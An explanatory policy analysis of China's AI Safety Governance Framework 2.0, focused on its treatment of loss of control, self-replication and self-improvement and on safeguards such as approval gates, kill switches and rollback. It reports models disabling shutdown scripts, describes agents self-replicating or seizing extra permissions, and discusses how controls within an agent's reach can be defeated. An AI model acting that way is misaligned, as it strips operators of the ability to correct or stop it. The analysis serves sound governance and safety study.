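# Loss of control and self-improvement in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

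## What is the AI Safety Governance Framework, and what legal force does it have?

The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) is a Chinese guidance document on the risks of artificial intelligence and ways to reduce them. It is published by National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts China's national standards on cybersecurity and much of AI safety. The second edition, Framework 2.0, appeared on 15 September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it, including falling demand for labour, help with weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that escape human control. The framework recommends technical safeguards and policy measures to address these risks, but it creates no legal duties and carries no penalties.

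The first edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), dates from 9 September 2024. TC260 released the latest edition, version 3.0, on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

### Who wrote it

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's chief regulator of the internet, data and AI services, guided the work on Framework 2.0. According to its announcement, reproduced in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the national response centre for computer emergencies (CNCERT/CC) organised AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write the text together. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that the acknowledgements list the most influential technical organisations close to the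 government, leading laboratories, universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Some of the firms that develop China's AI models therefore contributed to the framework's advice on AI development.

TC260 answers to two authorities. According to Xinhua's report on version 1.0, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), the committee was formed by the Standardization Administration, which runs the national standards system. Sheehan and Singer place it under the CAC, alongside CNCERT/CC. The link to the CAC matters more for the framework's weight, because the CAC also led the drafting of China's main binding rules on generative AI, the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reads the annual editions as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI without rushing out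 new binding law.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic, though they found signs that it was also meant for foreign governments. If it were mainly diplomacy, its recommendations would be a poor guide to what Chinese regulators intend at home. The signs of a foreign audience are that an official English translation came out with the Chinese text, and that the stated purpose of version 1.0 was to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping launched in October 2023. But version 2.0 was released at China's own cybersecurity week, and Chinese diplomats took a different AI initiative to the United Nations a week later. Version 1.0 had also led to new Chinese standards within a year. These standards are better evidence of a domestic audience than the choice of venue, which required nothing of the organisers.

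### What it contains

Framework 2.0 opens with principles of governance. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, lists prudent openness to innovation, quick adjustment to new risks, a mix of technical and managerial safeguards, and international cooperation. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in *China Daily*, reports that this edition adds a principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control.

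The drafters then sort the risks into three categories:

- Inherent risks come from the technology itself. Examples are biased training data, or a model whose reasoning nobody can explain.
- Application risks come from its use, as when a criminal produces deepfakes or a faulty system disrupts a power grid.
- Derivative risks are the wider effects on society and the environment, such as weaker demand for labour and heavy use of electricity and water. The warnings about AI that replicates itself and vies with people for control also belong here.

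Framework 2.0 lists technical countermeasures for particular risks, with cross-references between the two lists. For example, it warns that extremists could exploit models' training data, which may include the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the ability of some systems to look up documents while answering. The matching countermeasure is to keep sensitive material from those fields out of the training data. Other countermeasures are less substantial. A flaw in an open-source model, which anyone can download and adapt, can spread into every product that other firms build on it, but the framework asks only for stronger assessment of how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer call the countermeasures on open-source risk "unsatisfying", though they count it as progress that the document acknowledges the risk.

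After the technical countermeasures, the framework sets out governance measures for the state and industry as a whole: legislation, ethical review, ways to trace AI-generated content, a safety assessment system and shared risk databases. The safety guidelines cover each stage of an AI system's life, from research and development through deployment and operation to use. Geopolitechs counts more than thirty measures in these guidelines. For example, a company should check outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment. During operation, it should keep logs, and its users should avoid entering sensitive data.

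Framework 2.0 also grades risks by how capable the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for Europe, translates the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious in its notice *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The scheme is general, and the drafters expect each sector's regulators to adapt it. A new appendix lists fundamental principles for trustworthy AI, starting with human control.

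### Where it stands among Chinese norms

The framework comes below China's statutes, regulations, ministry rules and technical standards. The Legislation Law ranks statutes above the regulations of the State Council (the central government), and those regulations above the rules of individual ministries. Technical standards fall under a separate law, the Standardization Law, under which some are compulsory and most are voluntary.

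| Type of norm | Who issues it | What it can compel | What follows from ignoring it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute (法律) | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Any duty the constitution allows | Every kind of penalty, including prison where the act is a crime | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | The State Council | Duties that carry out a statute or fall within the State Council's own powers | Fines, loss of licences, closure; no detention on the regulation's own authority | Regulations on Network Data Security Management |
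| Departmental rule (部门规章) | Ministries and agencies such as the CAC | Duties with a basis in a statute or an act of the State Council | Penalties from higher law; on the rule's own authority, only warnings, public criticism and limited fines | Interim Measures |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body with its authorisation | Technical requirements for products and services | A ban on selling or providing what falls short, with penalties under other laws | Standard on labelling AI-generated content |
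| Recommended standard (GB/T) | The national standards authorities | Nothing by itself | No penalty, unless a law, regulator or contract requires compliance | Basic safety requirements for generative AI services |
| Technical document of a standards committee | A committee such as TC260 | Nothing | No penalty | Framework 2.0 |

The CAC itself gave Framework 2.0 the lowest standing, describing it in its announcement as a "technical document" of TC260 (the English version uses an older name for the committee). Even a recommended standard is more formal, because it needs approval from the national authorities and has an effective date. One such standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), contains the basic safety requirements for generative AI services. It was published in April 2025 and took effect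 that November. Even so, the introduction to the English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questions whether the standard's stricter measures can be enforced, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers and how quickly they release new models.

A laboratory that disregarded every recommendation in Framework 2.0 would therefore face no fine or suspension for doing so. If the same conduct broke a statute or departmental rule, the laboratory could still be penalized under that statute or rule.

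Sheehan and Singer state that the framework "is not a binding regulatory document". Press coverage can make it sound firmer, as when Jiang writes that the appendix on trustworthy AI "mandates" ultimate human control. But the sentence that Sheehan and Singer quote from that appendix is worded as advice: "A human control system should be established at critical stages of AI systems". The other editions are also advisory. The lawyer Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, described version 1.0 as "non-binding yet helpful guidance", and China's foreign ministry presented version 3.0 as a set of recommendations, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

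The nearest American counterpart, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, is also voluntary. Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese authorities to turn their guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than American authorities will. In September 2026, The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that China was drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence).

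### One Chinese word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists usually separate AI safety, which is about accidents and unintended behaviour, from AI security, which is about attackers. The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) covers both, so translators have to pick one. On the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), 安全 is translated as "Safety" in the title and as the "security" in "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Xinhua's English report of 2024 and Mark's note both called version 1.0 a "security" governance framework, while TC260's own English text of the same document uses "safety".

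The framework is broad partly because 安全 means both "safety" and "security". In English, data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false examples in a model's training data, is a security problem, while a model that invents facts is a safety problem. Both are 安全 risks, and so is the spread of content that the Communist Party considers harmful, which Sheehan and Singer identify as the main concern behind China's binding AI rules so far. The English title of a Chinese rule is therefore a poor guide to its subject, since a rule on "AI security" may deal with loss of control and one on "AI safety" may deal mostly with what chatbots tell their users.

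### Loss of control, self-replication, self-improvement and internal use

Loss of control (失控) is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The Chinese term is looser than this. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. According to the glossary, 失控 in general use can mean that a thing stops working according to set rules or human wishes, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A chatbot that ignores an instruction fits the first meaning, even if its owner can still switch it off. An example closer to the second comes from industry reports, cited by the drafters of version 3.0, of models that were ordered to shut down but altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried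 on with their task. The operators of such a model have lost one safeguard, but they lose control only if no other working safeguard is left.

Self-replication means that an AI system makes a working copy of itself, on the same machine or another, without a person doing it. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, likewise counts replication as successful only when it happens "under no human assistance". For example, a model with access to a company's servers might copy the files that hold its trained parameters to a second server, install the software it needs there and start the copy running. If an engineer took the same steps, the engineer would only be deploying the model. Self-replication does not necessarily lead to loss of control, since the company may find and delete the copy, but it makes a shutdown harder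 because the operators must find and stop every copy.

Self-improvement means that an AI system raises its own capability, or builds a more capable successor, with little or no human work. For example, a model might design a better training method, run the experiments to test it and train the next model with it. Self-improvement is a matter of degree, depending on how much of the work humans do. A programmer who accepts a few lines of code from an AI assistant still does most of the work. In the preface to version 3.0, the drafters use the phrase 自我递归提升, "recursive self-improvement", for the process in which each improvement helps to produce the next. They ask whether its speed and direction could outrun human foresight and control.

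The Interim Measures apply only once a developer offers a service to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover internal use. Internal use means that a developer uses its own model inside the organisation, including for AI research, without offering it to outsiders. For example, a company might finish training a model in January, use it to write code and run experiments for the next model until June, and release neither. During those months, the model could copy itself or help build its successor, just as it could after a release.

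## What does version 2.0 say about AI replicating itself and escaping human control?

Framework 2.0 has one short passage on AI systems that escape human control. The passage mentions self-replication but not self-improvement or the use of AI to build more capable AI. It describes a sudden leap in machine intelligence without specifying the cause.

Version 2.0 discusses self-replication and escape from human control in a single sentence, under the heading “自我意识”觉醒、脱离人类控制 ("awakening of 'self-awareness', escape from human control"). It says that "in the future, one cannot rule out" (未来，不排除) AI making an unexpected leap in intelligence, acquiring outside resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, which brings the risk that AI will try to contest control with humans. Tsinghua CISS reprints the heading and sentence in its glossary.

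"One cannot rule out" is a weak claim, and version 2.0 gives no probability and no date beyond "in the future". It is more definite about neighbouring risks such as job loss, which it presents as a current trend. Jiang quotes it as saying that AI "is accelerating" changes in the economy and reducing demand for traditional labour.

### How the English versions change the sentence

The Chinese text lists the steps without stating that one causes the next. Jiang's English translation keeps this structure, with AI "autonomously acquiring external resources, self-replicating, developing self-awareness and seeking external power". The English version in the Tsinghua CISS glossary adds causal links. It says that the leap in intelligence enables AI to gather resources, copy itself and become self-aware, and that all of this "could drive AI to seek external power". The glossary's version is probably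 TC260's own translation, since its passage on weapons shares several exact phrases with the English text that Sheehan and Singer quote.

The difference matters because many people doubt that a machine could be conscious. The glossary's English can suggest that AI would seek power because it has become self-aware, and anyone who rejects machine consciousness could then dismiss the whole warning. The Chinese sentence is harder to dismiss this way, because a system that copied itself and took over other computers would have taken two of the listed steps whether or not it was aware of anything.

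Still, the drafters put awareness first in the heading, and Jiang introduces the passage as a warning about AI self-awareness. The quotation marks around 自我意识 ("self-awareness") in the heading might mean that the drafters use the word loosely, for a system that pursues its own goals. This is only a guess, because the word appears without quotation marks in the sentence under the heading.

Chinese researchers had raised the subject before. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) listed uncontrollable autonomous consciousness as a source of risk from artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities), along with models that nobody can interpret and unreliable algorithms and hardware. They proposed assessing a system's capability, motivation and behaviour separately, whereas the sentence in Framework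 2.0 combines them.

### Which steps could a laboratory test for?

Framework 2.0 advises developers to test regularly whether a model could pose a risk of loss of control. Some of the steps in the passage give testers much more to observe than others.

| Step in the passage | Chinese | What kind of thing it is | What a test could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected leap in intelligence | 智能化水平“跃迁” | A change in capability | Whether a new model scores far above forecasts, but only once the model exists |
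| Acquiring outside resources | 自主获取外部资源 | A behaviour | Whether a model in a sealed environment obtains money, accounts or computing power that nobody gave it |
| Self-replication | 自我复制 | A behaviour | Whether a second working copy is running |
| Self-awareness | 产生自我意识 | A mental state | Nothing conclusive |
| Seeking power | 寻求外部权力 | A behaviour with an implied motive | Whether a model takes permissions that its task does not need |
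| Contesting control with humans | 与人类争夺控制权 | A behaviour and its outcome | Whether a model resists shutdown in a simulation, but not how a real struggle would end |

Self-replication is the easiest to check, because at the end of the test a second copy is either running or not. But if a model copies itself when the tester orders it to, the result shows only that it can. The word 自主 ("on its own") in the passage describes a model that acts without such an order. To test for that, the tester could assign an ordinary task in which a second copy would be useful and see whether the model makes one. If it does not, that is only mildly reassuring, since the model might act differently in a situation the tester did not think of.

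Power-seeking is harder to interpret. Suppose an AI agent repairing a website finds an administrator's password and uses it to give itself wider access. The tester can see the new access in the logs, but not the reason for it. Wider access helps with almost any task, including this one, so the agent could take it without any desire for power. Either way, the operators have a problem, because the agent now has permissions they never meant to give it.

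Self-awareness is the only step without a workable test. A tester can check whether a model has accurate information about itself, for instance whether it recognises text it wrote earlier, but this practical self-knowledge would not show that the model experiences anything. A model trained on human writing can also talk fluently about an inner life whether or not it has one. But the danger does not depend on this step. Without 产生自我意识 ("develops self-awareness"), the sentence would still describe a system that becomes more capable, spreads to other machines and resists human control.

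Researchers have not settled how to turn test results into an estimate of the overall risk, even for the observable steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate sections on assessing loss-of-control risk and evaluating AI systems.

### A leap in intelligence is not the same as self-improvement

The Chinese word for the leap, 跃迁, is also the physics term for an electron's jump between energy levels. It conveys suddenness but doesn't specify a cause. Engineers could bring about such a leap by training a larger model, finding a better training method or connecting an existing model to new tools. According to Jiang, the preface to Framework 2.0 similarly describes recent breakthroughs as "beyond expectation", and its examples include reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Human researchers developed those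 models, so an unexpected leap need not involve self-improvement.

Self-improvement need not involve a leap. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines full recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. This definition requires neither surprise nor awareness. Axios reported in August 2026 that the industry had not reached that point, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. A company could reach it gradually by handing these jobs to its models one at a time over several years, and could forecast each gain correctly.

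A system could also improve itself without being aware of itself. For example, a program could make a small change to the code for training a model, train a model with the changed code and test it on a fixed set of problems. If the new model scores higher than the old one, the program keeps the change and lets the new model suggest the next change. Each round needs a way to generate changes and a score to compare, but none of the models needs a concept of itself. Animals' eyes improved through a comparable process of variation and natural selection, with no awareness directing it.

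A model can replicate itself without improving, because a copy of its parameters on another server has the same abilities as the original. Computer worms have copied themselves across networks for decades without becoming more intelligent. Conversely, a model could help train a better successor inside one data centre without copying itself anywhere.

Replication and self-improvement can still reinforce each other. A thousand copies of a model can run a thousand experiments at once, which could speed up the search for a better model, and a more capable model would probably be better at getting copies past security systems. Anyone worried about one therefore has reason to watch for the other, but the evidence is different. Replication would show up in server logs and network traffic, and self-improvement in how much of the research the models do and how fast their successors improve.

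On a generous reading, self-improvement could be one cause of the leap, since the drafters exclude no cause. But the passage does not mention, as a warning sign for developers, how much of a company's research its own models carry out. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), published two months after Framework 2.0, is more explicit about AI research and development, which it names as an example of a high-stakes setting for AI, alongside the military and critical infrastructure.

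### Why the passage appears among the social risks

Version 2.0 places the passage about AI fighting humans for control among the derivative risks, the category for wider effects on society and the environment. This category also includes rising electricity use and emotional dependence on chatbots. Geopolitechs attributes the category to version 1.0, but SESEC and Jiang both report that it was new in version 2.0.

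The category "derivative risks from AI applications" is an odd fit for self-replication if one sorts risks by cause, because the name suggests that the danger starts when people put AI to use. A model that copied itself to another server during training would have no users and no effect on society yet. The cause would lie in the technology, as it does for the inherent risks.

Classifying loss of control as a derivative risk makes more sense if the drafters sorted these risks by the scale of the harm. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reads the category this way. Jiang reports that Wang sees it as extending beyond familiar topics such as harmful content to the structure of society and humanity's long-term survival. On this reading, loss of control belongs in the category because everyone would bear the consequences, wherever the failure began.

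The framework classes loss of human control as a derivative risk, but its safety guidelines start with research and development, so its advice is not limited to AI products on the market. A development team could still miss the risk if it read only the list of inherent risks and assumed that derivative risks were a matter for the government.

### The principle on preventing loss of control

Version 2.0 adds a governance principle titled 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application, preventing loss of control"). As reproduced by Tsinghua CISS, the principle calls for a set of basic norms for trustworthy AI, covering technical safeguards, value alignment (making a system's goals match human values) and cooperation in governance. The norms are meant to ensure that the technology develops in a safe, reliable and controllable way, to guard strictly against loss-of-control risks that threaten humanity's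 survival and development, and to keep AI 始终 ("always") under human control.

The principle is broader than the risk passage. It concerns whether people are still in control, and does not mention self-awareness, replication or a leap. If a company's models redesigned their successors faster than its staff could review the changes, the company would be departing from the principle, even though the risk passage does not mention such a case. Although the title refers to "application", the text covers 技术演进, the evolution of the technology, which includes work inside laboratories.

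The English version's glossary translates 失控风险 ("loss-of-control risks") as "uncontrolled risks", which could mean any danger that nobody has dealt with. The Chinese uses 失控 in both the title and the text, so the principle is plainly about losing control of AI.

The principle does not define human control, and "always" is a demanding standard if control means approving every action. Tsinghua CISS suggests borrowing two tests from international law for whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered particular acts.

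The two tests can give different results when applied to AI. Suppose a company gives an agent a budget and a goal, and the agent works overnight. The company has overall control of the agent, but effective control only of the actions that someone ordered. If the principle required effective control of every action, it would rule out autonomous agents altogether, and the drafters show no sign of intending that. The appendix on trustworthy AI supports a looser reading. According to Sheehan and Singer, it calls for human control at critical stages, so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". Under that reading, an agent could act alone most of the time, as long as someone could overrule it.

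Two Chinese experts have explained why the principle matters. According to Jiang, Wang wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that the change was a "major leap" in the logic of governance, because the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into policy, including "AI evolving uncontrollable behavior". This example concerns a system's behavior and doesn't mention consciousness. Sheehan and Singer, who quote Hong, caution that such commentaries are an imperfect guide to how officials will apply the framework. They also see a political motive for the concern, since an AI system that escaped human control would escape the Communist Party's control too.

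### How the framework's notion compares with published definitions

Framework 2.0 uses 失控 (loss of control) for very different kinds of events. In the principle, it refers to a threat to humanity's survival. Another passage, quoted in the Tsinghua CISS glossary, calls for emergency measures to keep loss-of-control incidents from happening or growing (扩大), which implies that such an incident can start small. The framework also uses 失控 for loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger there is that terrorists learn to build weapons with the help of an AI system that does what they ask.

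The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control more strictly, as a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from the limits people authorised that the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" the unwanted outcomes. A model that copied itself against its instructions would have left those limits, but its operators would still have control as long as they could delete the copy.

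The Institute for Security and Technology's definition of loss of control doesn't depend on the system's motives. It would cover faulty trading software that nobody could stop, even if the software had no goals beyond its orders. Framework 2.0's risk passage is narrower, describing a system that seeks power and tries to take control. But it also covers failed attempts, because the risk in its last clause is that AI will try (谋求) to contest control.

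The Tsinghua CISS glossary uses a looser definition. Li Qiang, the law professor who wrote the entry, drew on the passage from Framework 2.0 but left out the leap, the awareness and the search for power. Li's definition keeps the two general meanings of 失控, so it covers a system that departs from human intentions or one that people cannot effectively supervise and intervene in.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, also found that published definitions varied widely. It reviewed 130 works, drew 12 concrete scenarios from them and compared these by how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to stop. It proposed three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm, but too little for the US government to treat it as a national event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss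 of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. Apollo Research argues that governments which confuse these degrees could overreact to minor failures and prepare too little for serious ones.

Framework 2.0 is open to this criticism because it uses 失控 for both an incident that might grow and a threat to humanity's survival. Its five risk levels separate minor risks from extreme ones, but the criteria for setting them do not include how hard an event would be to stop. However, the three degrees have no clear place for the outcome that most resembles the framework's warning. If an AI system won the contest for control and people survived but could never regain it, the loss would be too permanent to count as bounded, but it would not count as strict because humanity would not be extinct.

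## What safeguards does version 2.0 recommend during research and development?

Framework 2.0 advises developers to test their models regularly for loss-of-control risk, keep earlier versions they can return to, and exclude material on weapons of mass destruction from the training data. It also recommends human control at "critical stages" and emergency shutdown mechanisms, but neither is specific to research. Much of the advice concerns ordinary faults and misuse, and only part of it concerns systems that resist their operators.

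The recommendations come from the technical countermeasures, the life-cycle guidelines and the appendix on trustworthy AI. Version 1.0 had separate guidelines for developers, providers and users, but SESEC reports that version 2.0 arranges them by life-cycle stage, so advice on the research stage applies to whoever trains the model.

| Recommendation | Stage | Who would have to act | Risk | Bearing on loss of control |
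|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control system, with the final decision left to people | "Critical stages", before or after release | Developer or operator | Loss of control | Direct |
| Circuit breakers and one-click control | None given; for "extreme situations" | Whoever runs the system | Loss of control | Direct |
| Regular tests for loss-of-control risk | Recurring | Developer | Loss of control | Direct |
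| Value alignment | Mainly training | Developer | Systems whose goals conflict with human values | Direct |
| Version rollback | Research and development | Developer | Faulty or compromised versions | Incidental |
| Exclusion of sensitive data | Before training | Developer | Help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Incidental |
| Adversarial training | Training | Developer | Inputs designed to mislead a model | Incidental |
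| Explainability | Mainly research | Developer | Reasoning that nobody can follow | Incidental |

Internal use is hard to classify under this scheme. A company that uses an unreleased model to write code for the next one is still doing research, but the model is also in operation. The company should keep logs of what the model does if the advice on operation applies, but it is less clear that it should if only the advice on research applies.

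### Human control at critical stages

The appendix recommends human control at critical stages, but Sheehan and Singer don't quote a list of those stages, so a laboratory might have to choose its own. Sensible choices are the start of a large training run, a model's first access to the internet, and the point at which an agent's changes enter the code that trains the next model.

In software, this kind of control can be an approval gate. If an agent proposes a change to the training code, the gate holds the change until an engineer approves it with a credential that the agent cannot use. If the engineer refuses or does not answer, the code stays as it was. A gate that let changes through after an hour without an answer would leave the final decision to the agent whenever the engineer was unavailable.

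The engineer also has to be able to judge the change. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to a decision process does not inherently ensure better outcomes, often because of poor implementation or a lack of control over the system. An engineer who receives 300 changes a day will soon approve most of them without reading them, while formally keeping the final decision. The laboratory could send people only the riskiest changes, but if an agent chooses them, people see only what the agent passes on.

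The EU's AI Act is more specific about what the overseer must be able to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarises Article 14 as requiring that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it and to "disregard, override or reverse the output".

According to Jiang, the appendix also covers value alignment. Developers pursue alignment mostly in training, for example by rewarding the behaviour they want. They also need human control in case alignment fails or nobody can tell whether it has succeeded. A developer can check a shutdown mechanism by using it, but a model that behaves well in every test may still have goals that the tests did not reveal.

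### Circuit breakers and one-click control

To counter loss of control, the framework suggests "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control". An electrical circuit breaker cuts the current automatically when it passes a set limit. The equivalent for an AI agent is a monitoring program that halts the agent if, for example, it contacts an unapproved server or exceeds its computing limit. One-click control presumably means that a person can stop the system with a single command. The automatic mechanism works without supervision but responds only to events its designers anticipated, while a person who is watching may notice other problems.

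Both mechanisms need to be out of the agent's reach. The Singapore Consensus cites a case study by IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, which recommends running kill switches on a control system separate from the agent. The drafters of version 3.0 cite industry reports of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, which they could do because they had access to them. A switch that cut the machine's power from outside would have been much harder for the models to disable.

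A shutdown command would also not stop any copy the agent had already made on an outside server, so the circuit breaker would have to prevent self-replication by blocking the outgoing transfer.

It is unclear whether the framework recommends these controls for development or only for operation. Sheehan and Singer report that the controls are for "extreme situations", without naming a stage. Geopolitechs lists kill switches among the technical measures, but not among its examples for any life-cycle stage. The Singapore Consensus links them to "highly autonomous operations".

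None of these accounts limits the controls to products on the market. The most natural reading is that they apply wherever the risk arises, including a laboratory where an agent runs experiments. But a company could put kill switches only on released products without contradicting the wording that Sheehan and Singer quote.

Even a kill switch meant only for operation requires work during development. According to guidance from the University of York, if a system's safety depends on turning itself off, people need sufficient confidence before operation that it will do so. Developers can gain that confidence by building the switch early and testing it. The guidance distinguishes systems that people can turn off harmlessly from those that must keep running. Most research agents can be turned off harmlessly because stopping one wastes only some computing time, whereas stopping a system that balances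 a power grid could cause a blackout. Kill switches are therefore easier to use in a laboratory than in many places where AI is deployed.

### Rollback and testing

Geopolitechs gives version rollback as an example of the measures that version 2.0 recommends for research and development. Developers save copies of a model as they work on it. If version 8 of the model starts to ignore its permission limits after a round of training, they can withdraw it and return to version 7.

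Rollback is only an incidental safeguard against loss of control, because it works only if developers can still take the faulty model offline. It also cannot undo what the model has already done, such as sending data to another company. If the earlier version already had the fault, restoring it won't remove the fault. When AI agents write some of the training code, developers have to restore the code as well as the model's parameters, or the next training run could reproduce the fault.

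Regular testing addresses loss of control directly, but "regularly" does not specify when to test. A company could test every three months, but a model can improve a great deal in that time, and a new tool can suddenly change what it can do. Testing when these changes happen would catch more of them. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example safety framework in which a hypothetical developer runs further evaluations at trigger points during development.

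The EU also puts more pressure on developers to do this work. According to Apollo Research, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI classifies loss of control as a systemic risk, which the companies it covers must assess and mitigate.

Better timing would not make the tests reliable. Sheehan and Singer describe the science of measuring AI safety as relatively immature in China and elsewhere, and judge that China's system for evaluating frontier risks (those from the most capable models) lags behind the American one. The framework recommends establishing a national safety assessment system, which could improve the methods over time.

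### Training data and other incidental safeguards

Developers have to exclude sensitive data before training starts. They can filter out documents that explain how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. Removing the knowledge after training is harder. Chinese researchers are working on ways to make models unlearn harmful data, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

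A model that has learned ordinary chemistry may still work out some of what the filter removed. The filter also doesn't affect documents that a system looks up while answering. It does little to keep an AI system under control, because a model without the removed knowledge could still copy itself or resist shutdown, though it might do less harm if it escaped.

Geopolitechs also lists adversarial training and explainability among the technical measures. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model with misleading inputs and train it to resist them, which makes it harder for an outsider to hijack an agent. Better explanations of a model's reasoning could reveal that it plans to get around a restriction. Both measures address more general weaknesses but would also help against loss of control.

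### Grading a research agent

The risk grading is meant to match safeguards to the level of danger. It assigns one of five levels based on the nature of the application, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer report a rule for turning these three factors into a level, and different rules can give the same system different levels.

Consider a hypothetical agent that 12 researchers use inside an AI company. It writes training code, runs experiments on the company's computers and can work for days without help. Compare it with a simple public chatbot that gives 50 million people advice on cooking. Suppose a regulator scores each factor from 1 to 5, combines the scores and matches the result to the framework's five levels:

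| | Research agent | Cooking chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Level of intelligence | 5 | 2 |
| Nature of the application | 3 | 2 |
| Scale | 1 | 5 |
| Grade from the average | 3 (considerable) | 3 (considerable) |
| Grade from the cube root of the product, rounded | 2 (moderate) | 3 (considerable) |
| Grade from the highest score | 5 (extremely serious) | 5 (extremely serious) |

The scores are only illustrative, but they show how the agent's high capability raises its grade while its small scale lowers it. Averaging the scores gives the agent and the cooking chatbot the same grade. Multiplying them puts the chatbot above the agent because the agent has few users. Using the highest score gives both the top grade, and a regulator who treated both as extremely serious would waste a lot of effort on the chatbot.

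Scale makes sense as a factor for harms that grow with the number of users. Wrong advice on food safety does more damage if it reaches 50 million people than 12. Loss of control depends more on what the agent can access, such as computing power, passwords and outside networks. A regulator could interpret "scale" as the number of copies running, in which case the research agent might score 4 or 5. But SESEC, like Sheehan and Singer, describes the factor as the scale of the application, which suggests it means how widely people use the application.

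Giving more weight to intelligence would raise the agent's grade, but capability is also an incomplete guide to risk. A very capable agent in a sealed environment may be less dangerous than a weaker one with an administrator's password. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) argues that loss of control doesn't depend on capability alone, and assesses the risk using three factors of its own.

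A model still in training is even harder to grade. It has no users and perhaps no settled purpose, so graders have little to assess for two of the three factors. TC260's planned grading standard may not solve this, since its title refers to AI applications.

### What is missing, and whether later standards can supply it

Geopolitechs, SESEC, and Sheehan and Singer do not report any of the following in Framework 2.0:

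- capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards
- conditions for stopping a training run
- a duty to report dangerous test results
- an outside audit before release
- specific rules for AI agents that do AI research

These accounts describe only a few of the thirty or more life-cycle measures, so the text may include a capability threshold or a condition for stopping training that they omit. But Sheehan and Singer discuss the text's treatment of catastrophic risks at some length, and would probably have mentioned either one.

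Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), published seven months before Framework 2.0, offered a precedent for such thresholds. It sets "critical capability levels" for misuse and for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. The company evaluates how close its models are to these levels and applies safeguards accordingly. Framework 2.0's risk levels are a poor substitute because having few users can keep a model's risk level down even as it becomes much more capable.

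*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* recommends focusing on effective measures that cause little disruption, and limiting capability only where lighter measures "demonstrably fall short". On this view, testing, rollback and human approval are a reasonable start, even without thresholds. However, the first clear evidence that these measures have failed might be an escape that nobody can reverse.

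A circuit breaker halts a running process. A company also needs conditions for stopping a model's training altogether, which a circuit breaker does not provide. One such condition could be that the model can replicate itself and the company has no reliable way to contain it. A later edition of METR's example framework includes a process for deciding whether to proceed with development, release or use. Without agreed conditions, managers would have to make that decision case by case, possibly while a competitor was about to release a rival model.

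Without reporting or outside audits, the company may be the only one to learn of a problem. Framework 2.0 recommends shared risk databases, and Sheehan and Singer note that it calls for countries to share information on new AI threats. Neither recommendation clearly means that a laboratory should report an unreleased model's attempt to copy itself.

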